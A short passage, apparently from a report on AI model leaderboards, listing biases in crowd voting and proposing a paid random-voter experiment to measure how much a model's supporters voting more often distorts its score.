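| A provider released the best of several variants | Estimate the excess from the number tested | That number is secret, or readers need an unbiased score |
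| One model's supporters voted more often | None without outside information | Always |

A platform could measure the last of these problems by choosing a tenth of its visitors at random, before showing them any answers, and paying them to vote. If nearly all of them voted, comparing their choices with those of ordinary visitors would show how much voting depends on which answer people prefer. Payment might encourage careless votes, so the platform would need to check for those. With a budget of 19,000 votes, the experiment would provide about 190 votes per model and a margin of roughly ±50 points, enough to detect a false lead of 70 points but not one of 7.
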